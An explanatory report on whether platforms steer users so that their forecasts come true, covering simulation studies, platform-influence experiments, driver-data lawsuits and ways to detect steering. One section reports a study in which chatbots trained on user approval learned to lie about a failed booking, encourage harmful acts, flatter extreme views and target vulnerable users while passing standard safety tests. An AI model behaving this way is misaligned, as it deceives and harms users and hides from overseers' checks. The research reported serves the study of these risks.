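The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts what she will click on and puts one type of article at the top of the page. She then clicks on an article according to her interests. Seeing a topic at the top always makes that type of user more interested in it, and users who like the top article become more likely to return relative to those who don't.

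Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial users. With population-based training, they replaced the four least accurate recommenders with copies of the four most accurate every ten steps. They ran the experiment 20 times with this copying and 20 times without it, using matching random starting points.

Copying made the recommenders more accurate and helped them improve faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a site's audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

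Users also changed when recommenders were trained without copying, because the rules of the simulation made some change inevitable. The evidence for the hidden incentive is therefore the difference between the two kinds of training. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with copying changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive.

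The results held across a range of settings, as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests (the rates were 0.03 and 0.003 in the main runs). If interests changed too quickly, the recommenders had to keep relearning what people liked.

#### A remedy that worked only in the small tests

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each system to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a system changes its environment for a later benefit, the next system to arrive there gets that benefit instead, so the copying no longer favours the system that made the change.

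In the two small tests, the remedy reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with only ten programs and copying after every round, where the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. When the researchers applied the remedy to Q-learning, every run passed.

It didn't work on the simulated news site. The recommenders with copying changed their users about as much as before, and those without copying learned less well. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences become less alike over time, so that the best recommendations for one are wrong for another. Audiences in different cities or age groups also differ, so a real platform could have the same problem.

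#### What a company might do by accident

A company could create a similar incentive without using population-based training. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a recommender on separate groups of users, and after a month adopts the version that predicted clicks best. That version may have learned the most about its users, or it may have made them the most predictable. If the company repeats this every month, it may gradually select for recommenders that make users more predictable, without anyone intending it.

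This is more plausible for a recommender than for the driver scores. A recommender's predictions determine what people see, so different versions of the recommender can affect them differently. If the company only puts the driver scores in a file for the insurer, the scores can't affect the drivers, and choosing the most accurate version would just select for better forecasting. The company would have to connect the scores to the notifications before the hidden incentive could arise.

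### Systems rewarded for clicks

Krueger and colleagues' news site measured success by accuracy. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a system with a more typical reward, clicks on political articles, and found that it too learned to change its users. They call this *user tampering*, meaning that a recommender influences a user's opinions to increase her long-term engagement.

To do this, the system only has to learn that some sequences of articles lead to more clicks. It doesn't need any representation of a user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a precise test, which compares the system with a copy trained on people whose interests never change in response to what they see. If the two make different recommendations in some situation, the original system is exploiting its influence.

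The simulation has five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. When left-wing or right-wing users see articles from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

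The system learned to exploit this rule with everyone except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending left-wing and centrist articles, which helped it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing articles, which by then were getting more clicks.

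Some simple arithmetic shows why this can pay. Thirty left-wing articles with a 40% chance of a click each would produce 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that chance to 75%. The system would get about one click from the eight and between 16 and 17 from the remaining 22, making about 17 altogether. (The figure of eight is an assumption and doesn't come from the simulation.)

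Making a user more likely to click can make them either more or less predictable. For a yes/no outcome, the unavoidable squared error is largest when the probability is 50%. Raising a user's chance of clicking from 40% to 75% reduces this error from 0.24 to 0.19, but raising it from 10% to 40% increases the error from 0.09 to 0.24. Russell's claim that platforms gain by making people more predictable therefore fits users who already click often better than those who rarely do.

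The simulation has only five users, and the researchers wrote the rule that makes them more extreme. They based the rule on research into how people react to opposing views on social media, but they describe it as greatly simplified. They used a basic form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best possible policy with enough training. The systems on large platforms have no such guarantee, so their training might produce a harmless policy and never reach the manipulative one.

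In these experiments, manipulation was a side effect of some other goal. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) asks what could happen if a designer wanted it. Sparr trained systems on simulated users whose political beliefs respond to what they see, using rewards designed to encourage manipulation. This is closer to Shmueli and Tafti's scenario, since someone deliberately chooses the outcome to steer people toward. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation was happening, or even that the methods available at the time could achieve it.

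### Chatbots rewarded for approval

A chatbot can influence users through what it writes, and its developer can use their ratings as a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, the training made responses like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

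Williams and colleagues set up four kinds of conversation:

- A user tells the chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and approves of responses that encourage her. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and she can't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
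- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will give better ratings later if she does it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made her much more likely to go ahead.
- A user asks a political question that reveals her opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The conversation about smoking most resembles predict-then-modify, because the model changed what the user did outside the conversation and her later ratings rewarded it for this. But no one had made a forecast for the model to match. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the feedback in this setting was unrealistic.

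The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by assuming that most users would not approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users approved of it, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

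The ride-sharing company would also need to treat similar drivers differently, and the chatbot experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting even when nobody writes a rule for it. The targeting can also be hard to notice. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same on standard tests for flattery and offensive language as it had before the training.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but made it discourage the user more often from booking at all.

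Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour. All the users were simulated, because Williams and colleagues thought a trial with real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a study with real people, also from 2024, in which Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings could learn to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

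Researchers have often expected manipulation to be worst in systems that plan far ahead, since these can change a person now and benefit later. Williams and colleagues tested this with conversations of up to ten steps. The training became unstable, and the models behaved no worse than those trained on one or two steps. This result reflects the training method more than the effects of long-term planning, but it also means that the harmful behaviour in these experiments didn't depend on planning far ahead. In the conversations about drugs and politics, the model gave only one response before the user rated it.

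## How much can platforms change behaviour, and has any been shown to do this?

Platforms can greatly change what people click on just by moving items up or down a page. Their measured effects on moods, opinions and votes are much smaller. Shmueli and Tafti cite no case of a platform predicting what users will do and then pushing them to do it, and the experiments, products and lawsuits that come closest do not show one either.

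### Measuring a platform's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed performative power, the most a platform can change its users' data on average, as a tool for competition authorities. These authorities struggle to say what market a platform is in when it serves several groups at once and charges some of them nothing. They define it as

$$P = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_a(u)\big)\right]$$

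Here $z(u)$ is user $u$'s current data, $z_a(u)$ is what it would be if the platform took action $a$, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The formula averages this distance over all $N$ users, using the action that makes the average largest. An investigator has to choose which people, data and actions to include. For the ride-sharing company, these might be its drivers, their phone use per hour and the notification schedules it could adopt.

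Suppose the company has three possible schedules. The first sends everyone more notifications, and each driver uses their phone 4 more times an hour. The second sends none, and each driver uses it 6 fewer times. The third sends more to light users and fewer to heavy users, so half the drivers use their phones 8 more times an hour and the other half 8 fewer. The changes under the third schedule average to zero, but every driver's use changes by 8, more than under either other schedule, so the company's performative power is 8.

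One experiment normally tests one action, so it gives only a lower bound on the platform's power to change behaviour. An investigator who tried the first schedule would measure a change of 4 and could conclude that the power was at least 4. Even a trial of the third schedule could mislead her. Nobody can observe the same driver in the same week with and without the new notifications, so experiments compare the averages of two groups, which would match here. She would find the effect only if she looked at light and heavy users separately.

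Performative power also limits what a platform can gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that when this power is small, a model trained only on existing data does almost as well after deployment as the best possible model. A simple argument, which is not in their paper, gives a similar limit when the forecast is already fixed. If a driver's behaviour moves by some distance, the gap between behaviour and forecast can shrink by at most that distance. A company that can move its drivers by no more than 3 on average therefore can't cut an average gap of 10 to less than 7. This limit would reassure an insurer only if it knew the furthest the company could move drivers, and an experiment gives only a lower bound on that.

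Hardt and colleagues also used a simplified market model to study what gives a firm this power. In the model, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, as video makers might change their videos to rank higher. A monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, and it has none unless its service is better than the alternatives. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero. But the people in this model know what the firm rewards and work out whether changing is worth the effort. Competition would protect a driver less from notifications whose purpose she doesn't know, because she would have no particular reason to switch to a rival app.

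### Adverts and search results

Hardt and colleagues took their first real figure from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. When someone searches for a keyword, the search engine uses a score to decide which advert goes in the first slot and which in the second. Narayanan and Kalyanam compared adverts on either side of the point where the order changes, because these have similar scores and differ mainly in position.

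An advert in the second slot got an average of 0.0233 clicks each time it appeared. Moving it to the first slot added 0.0048, an increase of about 21% but only about five extra clicks per thousand appearances. Hardt and colleagues treat 0.0048 as a lower bound on performative power, assuming that the adverts one person sees don't affect what other people click.

Unpaid search results show much larger effects. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured them without help from the search companies, using a purpose-built Chrome extension that could alter the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension randomly either left the page unchanged or made one of several changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the adverts. It only hid or reordered items, and the delay of about 40 milliseconds was too short for people to notice.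 It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

The extension ran from September 2023 to January 2024 on the browsers of 85 people, who made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case knowing they were in a study changed their behaviour at first. They also discarded clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

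| Change to the page | Fall in the result's click rate | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Google, first result moved to second place | 19 percentage points (from 43% to 24%) | 44% |
| Google, first result moved to third place | 27 percentage points | 63% |
| Google, second result moved to third place | 6 percentage points | 39% |
| Bing, first result moved to second place | 26 percentage points | 53% |

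The Bing figure is much less certain because it comes from about 1% of the clicks. On Google searches that normally bring up a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and the page also showed the box and adverts. These searches were only 3.2% of the total.

The result shown first got the most clicks on average in every arrangement the researchers tried. A forecast that the top result would be the most popular would have come true each time, as with the video site that prominently displays what it predicts people will watch. The experiment also found signs that Google's ranking reflected something it had learned about what people wanted, because the result Google originally ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

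The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample was not random. But the European Commission had reported a similar fall for a two-place drop in the UK, so the result probably isn't peculiar to these 85 people. Users will also put up with only so much rearrangement. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly because a Bing experiment for the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse.

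That investigation is a documented case of a platform steering people for its own benefit. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down the results and displaying Google's own prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate such power with a hypothetical comparison site. If the site got 80% of its visits from Google, and 70% of those while it was one of the top two results, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The Commission's case concerned where Google sent shoppers, and did not involve Google trying to make a forecast come true.

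### Moods, opinions and votes

Changing which link someone clicks is easier than changing how they feel or what they do away from the screen. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some of the positive posts by friends out of one group's feeds and some of the negative posts out of another group's. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.71 in the laboratory experiments with star ratings.

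Shmueli and Tafti cite Kramer and colleagues' experiment as showing that a platform has the power to make a prediction of depression come true, but it gives little support for that example. The experiment counted words and did not measure depression, and the effect on word counts was tiny. Some vulnerable users may have reacted more strongly, but an average can't show whether they did.

Later trials lasted longer or measured opinions directly. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes.

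Two newer studies of X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. People who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

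In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users to the algorithmic feed or the date-order feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine, but did not move towards a different party. Those who switched away from it did not move back to a comparable extent. The researchers think this is because people kept following the new accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow.

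This asymmetry affects how much the 2023 result can show. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, so they could have missed earlier influence that persisted after the algorithm was removed. A trial that switches a feature off may give a particularly low lower bound on that feature's influence.

Voting is one of the few offline behaviours that researchers have measured in very large trials, because US states keep public records of who voted. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed most of its adult US users a reminder to vote, usually with pictures of friends who said they had voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) found that people who saw the reminder with friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw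 no message.

Political adverts had a similarly small effect on turnout in 2020. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an eight-month online campaign against Donald Trump and found no detectable effect on turnout overall. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people a model had scored as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those scored as leaning towards Trump, though the fall, taken alone, could easily be due to chance.

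### Do platforms exaggerate their influence?

Some critics of Zuboff accept that platforms do harm but doubt that they can control people. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow argued that she too readily believes the companies' marketing claims about their power to persuade. In his view, much of what looks like persuasion is finding people who already want something, and the companies' real power comes from being monopolies. Tim Hwang, who commented on Facebook's predictions for The Intercept in 2018, later argued in his book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that online adverts work much less well than advertisers believe.

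*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) supports these doubts with an experiment in which eBay switched off some of its search adverts. When adverts no longer appeared for searches that included the word "eBay", almost all the people who would have clicked on them arrived through the ordinary search results instead. Adverts for other searches did bring in some new and occasional shoppers, but most of the money was spent on showing adverts to regular customers who would have bought anyway. Counting clicks would therefore have made the adverts look more effective than they were.

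Experiments can also find little or no effect because the effects of advertising are hard to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao analysed 25 large online advertising experiments. People's spending varies so much for other reasons that the typical experiment couldn't distinguish a campaign that lost money from one that was very profitable. A trial that finds no effect may therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter to the advertiser, but it makes very large effects unlikely.

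These results count against Zuboff's stronger claims that companies can shape behaviour towards "guaranteed outcomes". They count less against predict-then-modify, because the platform doesn't have to change anyone's mind or make a sale. It only has to shift people's behaviour by about the size of its forecast error, which may be small if the model is good.

### When a small push is enough

Whether a small push improves measured accuracy depends on what the customer compares. Suppose a platform's forecast for some measure of behaviour is off by 0.02 standard deviations on average, and the platform can push people by the same amount, the size of the effect in the emotional-contagion experiment. If the customer compares forecasts with outcomes for individual users, the push removes the bias but leaves the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error falls from 1.0004 to 1,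 a 0.04% improvement that no customer would notice.

Now suppose the customer only compares the average forecast with the average outcome across 10,000 users. If users behave independently, their individual differences mostly cancel out, and the noise variance is only 0.0001. The same push that barely improved individual forecasts now cuts the expected squared error from 0.0005 to 0.0001, a reduction of 80%.

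A political campaign that buys turnout forecasts might make such a comparison. Suppose a platform predicts that 60.4% of the 100,000 voters in a district will vote, when 60% would vote without prompting. Its forecast would be 400 votes too high, while chance would typically shift the total by about 155 votes. A reminder with the effect Facebook measured in 2010 would add about 390 votes and remove nearly all the bias.

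A platform selling scores for individuals, as the ride-sharing company does, would need larger pushes or a way to reduce the spread. The trials of feeds and adverts provide little evidence on either, because they tested whether a group's average moved and did not give each person a different target. Nobody seems to have published a test on real users of a platform that personalises its messages and keeps adjusting them, so it is unclear whether one would do better than these trials suggest.

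### Forecasts and driving data on sale

Platforms and data companies sell forecasts, or the data that goes into them. In addition to the purchase probability described earlier, Google Analytics gives businesses a *churn probability*, an estimate of how likely a recently active user of their site or app is to stay away for the next seven days.

Google could influence both outcomes. If a shop gets most of its visitors through Google searches, moving it from first to second place in the results would reduce those visits substantially and make forecasts of churn more accurate. But this would hurt a business whose goodwill and advertising Google wants. The shop wants its visitors to return, so it would be unlikely to value the more accurate forecast. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that Google steers people to match its predictions.

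In 2018, The Intercept described a Facebook "loyalty prediction" service that forecast which users would leave a brand. The forecasts drew on data such as users' location, their devices, the videos they watched and how similar they were to their friends. Facebook sold advertisers the chance to reach these users on Facebook itself, without handing over a list of names. Because it also controlled what else these users saw there, Facebook had both the forecasts and the means to influence behaviour.

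However, the brands wanted these forecasts to turn out false. Frank Pasquale compared the service to a "protection racket", because Facebook could watch for rivals trying to win over a brand's customers and then charge the brand for keeping them. That would give Facebook a reason to exaggerate the risk of losing customers, or even to create it by selling adverts to the rivals too. The arrangement wouldn't reward Facebook for accurate forecasts, and an advertiser could hardly check a forecast after trying to change the outcome.

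Driver data comes closest to Shmueli and Tafti's invented story, because insurers buy it to judge risk. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) ran a programme called Smart Driver that recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. According to Engadget's *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million*, GM sold the records to data brokers, and insurers used them to raise some people's premiums. GM offered dealerships bonuses for enrolling drivers, and state attorneys general said the company told more than 370,000 people they were not enrolled when they were.

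The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against GM over these practices in January 2025. Its final order, dated 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026), bans GM for five years from giving consumer reporting agencies data on drivers' location and behaviour. The order also requires GM, for 20 years, to get drivers' explicit consent before collecting or sharing data from their vehicles, with a few exceptions such as emergencies.

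GM then reached a $12.75 million settlement with California in May 2026, and agreed in October to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia. GM told KJZZ that it had ended Smart Driver in 2024 and that the agreement reinforced privacy steps it had already taken (*Arizona to receive a portion of $220 million settlement with GM*, 2026).

GM might have been able to influence the driving it recorded, for example by sending drivers messages about their braking. It had told them it would use the data to improve safety. But the regulators' published complaints concern how GM collected and sold the data, and do not allege that it encouraged anyone to drive in a particular way. GM sold records of past driving, so it had no forecast of its own to make more accurate by changing how people drove.

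Arity, a data company owned by the insurer Allstate, sells predictions. When it announced in October 2026 that it would buy the traffic-data company INRIX, Arity (2026) described its contribution as "predictive insights on driving behavior and risk". It says it has data on more than three trillion miles of driving, and that insurers, brands and public bodies use its services for pricing, marketing and safety.

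Much of the legal dispute is about how Arity gets this data. Motor1's *Allstate Allegedly Paid Smartphone App Developers to Track You* describes a lawsuit in which Texas accuses Arity of paying developers millions of dollars to put its tracking software in their apps. Texas says Allstate then sold other insurers access to the data, which they used to justify higher premiums. Allstate replied that Arity helps people get an accurate price after they consent, and that it complies with the law.

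The courts in the Texas case have not yet considered whether the accusations are true. A judge dismissed the case in April 2025 because neither company had enough connection with the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed, and at a hearing in May 2026 the appeal judges seemed divided over whether the state could sue Arity in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

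A separate case brought by drivers has progressed further. On 3 March 2026 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed three of their 38 claims and let the rest proceed against Allstate and Arity. CNA's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* names Life360, GasBuddy and Fuel Rewards among the apps that carried the software. Allstate argued that the drivers had not alleged that it captured their own data or that their premiums had gone up.

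According to National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026), the drivers allege in one of the surviving claims that the software tracks a phone's movement but can't reliably tell whether its owner is driving. It could record someone as a driver when she was on a bus, in a taxi or on a roller coaster. If so, an insurer could be buying inaccurate scores without anyone having changed her behaviour.

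Arity could try to influence drivers by sending notifications through the apps that carry its software, but the apps' developers would have to cooperate. Insurers that track driving say they reward good drivers with lower premiums, an open form of behaviour modification that gives a driver with a bad score a reason to prove the score wrong.

Insurers can also judge a risk score by the claims that follow. A company might take only a week to change how often people pick up their phones. Producing the predicted number of claims would be far harder, because crashes are rare and depend on many things besides phone use. In Shmueli and Tafti's story, the insurer makes the scheme easier by agreeing to measure risk by app use.

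| Seller | What it supplied | Could it influence the behaviour? | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probabilities of purchase and churn | Yes, through search results and adverts | A forecasting service, with no known pushing towards its forecasts |
| Facebook | Access to people predicted to leave a brand | Yes, through feeds and adverts | Adverts meant to make the forecast wrong |
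| GM | Records of driving | Possibly, through messages to drivers | Alleged collection and sale without proper consent |
| Arity | Driving data and predictions of risk | Possibly, with help from app developers | Similar allegations, which Allstate disputes |

### Has any platform been caught doing it?

A documented case would need evidence that a platform recorded a forecast for particular users, used it to decide what they would see, and did so to bring their behaviour closer to the forecast. The public evidence on these companies never shows all three. Google's treatment of rival shopping services shows deliberate influence but no forecast. Facebook's loyalty service combined forecasts with influence, but its aim was to prevent the predicted behaviour. In the driver-data cases, insurers paid for risk scores, but the published allegations don't include a claim that the sellers tried to make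 drivers behave as the scores predicted.

Ordinary targeted advertising doesn't show that a platform is using a predict-then-modify strategy, because the platform benefits from a sale whatever it predicted. It would be much stronger evidence if a platform hid products from people it predicted wouldn't buy them, since it would lose sales by doing so.

Shmueli and Tafti write that some firms have already shown that they can modify behaviour and have an incentive to do so. The experiments support this for clicks, and the Google Shopping case shows that a company may act on a commercial incentive to redirect them. Neither shows a company using that ability to improve its accuracy figures. Hardt and colleagues write more cautiously that making people more predictable "may be an objective worth pursuing" for firms that rely on prediction.

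The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists, because investigators were not looking for one. The regulators and drivers who sued GM and Allstate wanted to know who had collected the data, who had bought it and whether drivers had consented. They could answer those questions without comparing the notifications a driver received with the forecast made about her.

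## How could a customer or regulator detect it?

The most reliable way to detect a predict-then-modify strategy is to compare users the platform steered with similar users it left alone. Ordinary accuracy trials don't make this comparison, and neither do the experiments that businesses routinely run on platforms. Most tests that would make this comparison need the platform's cooperation or access to its records.

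### Would a customer's A/B test reveal it?

In an *A/B test*, a business randomly splits users into two groups, shows each group a different version of something, and compares the results. Shmueli and Tafti argue that such a test is unlikely to reveal the strategy. The customer doesn't know which users the platform has pushed, and random assignment spreads them evenly across the two groups. The push therefore changes both groups' averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

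This is correct if the push is the same size in both groups. Suppose the insurer tests two safe-driving messages. Without the ride-sharing company's notifications, drivers would use their phones an average of 24 times an hour after message A and 20 times after message B. If the notifications add 6 uses an hour in both groups, the averages become 30 and 26, and the insurer still measures the true difference of 4.

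The argument fails if the push depends on how far each driver is from the forecast, as it does in the driver story. Suppose the company has already forecast 30 for everyone and moves each driver halfway there. Group A goes from 24 to 27 and group B from 20 to 25, so the insurer measures a difference of 2. If the company moves drivers a fraction $k$ of the way, the insurer measures

$$4(1-k)$$

This calculation is not in Shmueli and Tafti's paper. It assumes that the company finalized its forecasts without knowing which message each driver would get.

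The insurer would then underestimate the effect of its safety message, because the company was undoing half of it. The test result would not show this, since a message that really reduced phone use by 2 would produce the same result. The insurer could repeat the test on drivers for whom the company had made no forecasts. A larger effect there would be suspicious, though those drivers might just respond better to the message.

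The distortion may also be too small to notice. If only a tenth of the drivers in the test belong to the showcase sample, the insurer measures 3.8 instead of 4. Shmueli and Tafti's practical conclusion is therefore sounder than their reasoning.

Shmueli later co-wrote a paper that qualifies the claim. In *Barriers to Academic Data Science Research*, Greene, Martens and Shmueli (2022) warn that a platform's interventions can mask, change or override the effects researchers are trying to measure. In a dating-site experiment they discuss, people who browsed anonymously got fewer matches because the people they looked at never learned of the visit. If the site's recommendation system had used its records of those visits, it might have suggested the visitors to the people they had looked at, and so offset the effect of browsing anonymously.

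### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the earlier phone-use example, a company with a poor model could report the same expected error, 25, as one with a perfect model. If a company moves every driver a fraction $k$ of the way to the forecast, a reported error of 25 means the unmodified error was $25/(1-k)^2$. That is 25 if $k$ is zero, 100 if it is a half and 625 if it is four-fifths. The insurer knows neither $k$ nor the unmodified error, so it can't work out either from the reported figure.

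The company itself could measure the unmodified error by choosing some drivers at random, not trying to influence their behavior, and checking its forecasts for them. It would not need to estimate the bias or the noise separately.

The insurer could also ask for the model's error from when the company first tested it, as Shmueli and Tafti suggest. But the insurer would have to take the company's word for that figure, and the figure would be misleading if the company had already been steering the people in its test data.

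### Four ways to test a prediction product

Suppose an honest company has a good model with an error of 25. Two other companies have a poor model with an error of 125, which falls to 25 when they push drivers towards the forecasts. One of them pushes only the showcase sample, while the other pushes all its drivers. Both stop after the sale. If nothing else changes and the companies follow the rules of each test, the insurer would see these errors:

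| Test | Honest company | Pushes the showcase sample | Pushes all its drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Holdout group | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| Sample drawn after the outcomes | 25 | About 125 | 25 |
| Back-test on earlier outcomes | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| Accuracy after purchase | 25 | 125 | 125 |

For a *holdout group*, the insurer waits until the company has fixed its forecasts and then picks half the drivers at random. The company may send these drivers its usual notifications but may not use the forecasts to choose them. If the forecasts turn out to be much more accurate for the other half, the company has probably been steering. A few dozen drivers would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the table. If the company moved drivers only a tenth of the way, the error would fall from 25 to about 20, and the insurer would need roughly 700 drivers in each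 half for an 80% chance of detecting it. (This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.)

The test's main weakness is that the company has to know which drivers to leave alone. If it secretly pushed them too, its forecasts would look equally accurate for both halves. Drivers can also influence one another, for example by copying friends who use the app more. Researchers can limit this problem by randomly assigning whole groups of people. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that the US Department of Education ran in 2014 in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. About half the schools, chosen at random, introduced a system that warns staff which students may drop out. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A similar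 design could test whether a platform's forecasts affect its users.

If the insurer chooses its sample late, the company can't know in advance which drivers will be checked. In Shmueli and Tafti's scenario, the company picks the showcase sample at the start, so it knows whom to push. Instead, the company could deposit forecasts for all its drivers with a third party, and the insurer could draw a random sample once the week was over. The company would then have to push nearly all its drivers to look accurate. If it pushed 1,000 of its 100,000 drivers, they would make up about 1% of the sample, and the expected error would be 124 instead of 125.

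A company with automated notifications might be able to do that with little effort, and this test would then miss it. The insurer would also rely on the company's own records of phone use. And if the company knew that the insurer worked in only one region, it could push only the drivers in that region.

In a *back-test*, the company applies its model to old data and forecasts outcomes that have already happened. For example, it might use drivers' records up to the end of 2024 to forecast their behaviour in 2025. If the deal was first discussed in 2026, the company can't have steered the drivers' 2025 behaviour towards forecasts it made for the deal.

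But the company may already know what happened in 2025. It could have trained the model on those outcomes, or tried many models and submitted the one that fitted best. The insurer can prevent this by using outcomes that only it knows, such as its drivers' claims. Claims are rare, though, so the test would need many drivers. A back-test also can't show whether the model still works, or whether the company was already steering drivers in 2025 for some other reason.

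The easiest test is to compare the scores' accuracy before and after the purchase, since the insurer only has to keep checking the scores it has bought. A sudden rise in error would be consistent with the company having stopped pushing drivers toward its predictions after the sale. But error could also rise because the new drivers differ from those in the trial, because the weather changed how people drive, or because the insurer itself changed how they drive, for example by raising premiums and so making them more careful.

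The insurer could remove that last explanation by collecting scores for a few weeks before using them to set premiums. But the insurer would still find nothing wrong if the company kept pushing the drivers it scored, and it would already have paid by the time it found a problem.

### Looking for the effect of a prediction in the records

A regulator with access to the platform's records could test whether the forecasts influenced behaviour. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied a method for this. The platform records each forecast along with the person's traits and the eventual outcome. An analyst then trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the traits and the forecast. If changing the forecast while keeping the traits the same changes the expected outcome, the forecast has an effect. In the do-notation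 introduced earlier, the analyst wants to know

$$E[y \mid x, do(\hat y)]$$

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues developed the method to help institutions anticipate the effects of changing their model, but it could also help detect steering.

Most models always give the same forecast to people with the same traits, which makes the strategy hard to detect. Suppose the ride-sharing company forecasts that every driver will use their phone 50% more than last week, but every driver uses it only 25% more. A driver who used it 20 times an hour last week gets a forecast of 30 and ends up at 25. Perhaps the drivers increased their use of their own accord, or perhaps they would have repeated last week's behaviour and the company moved them halfway to the forecast. The records fit both explanations, because no two drivers have the same past use and different forecasts.

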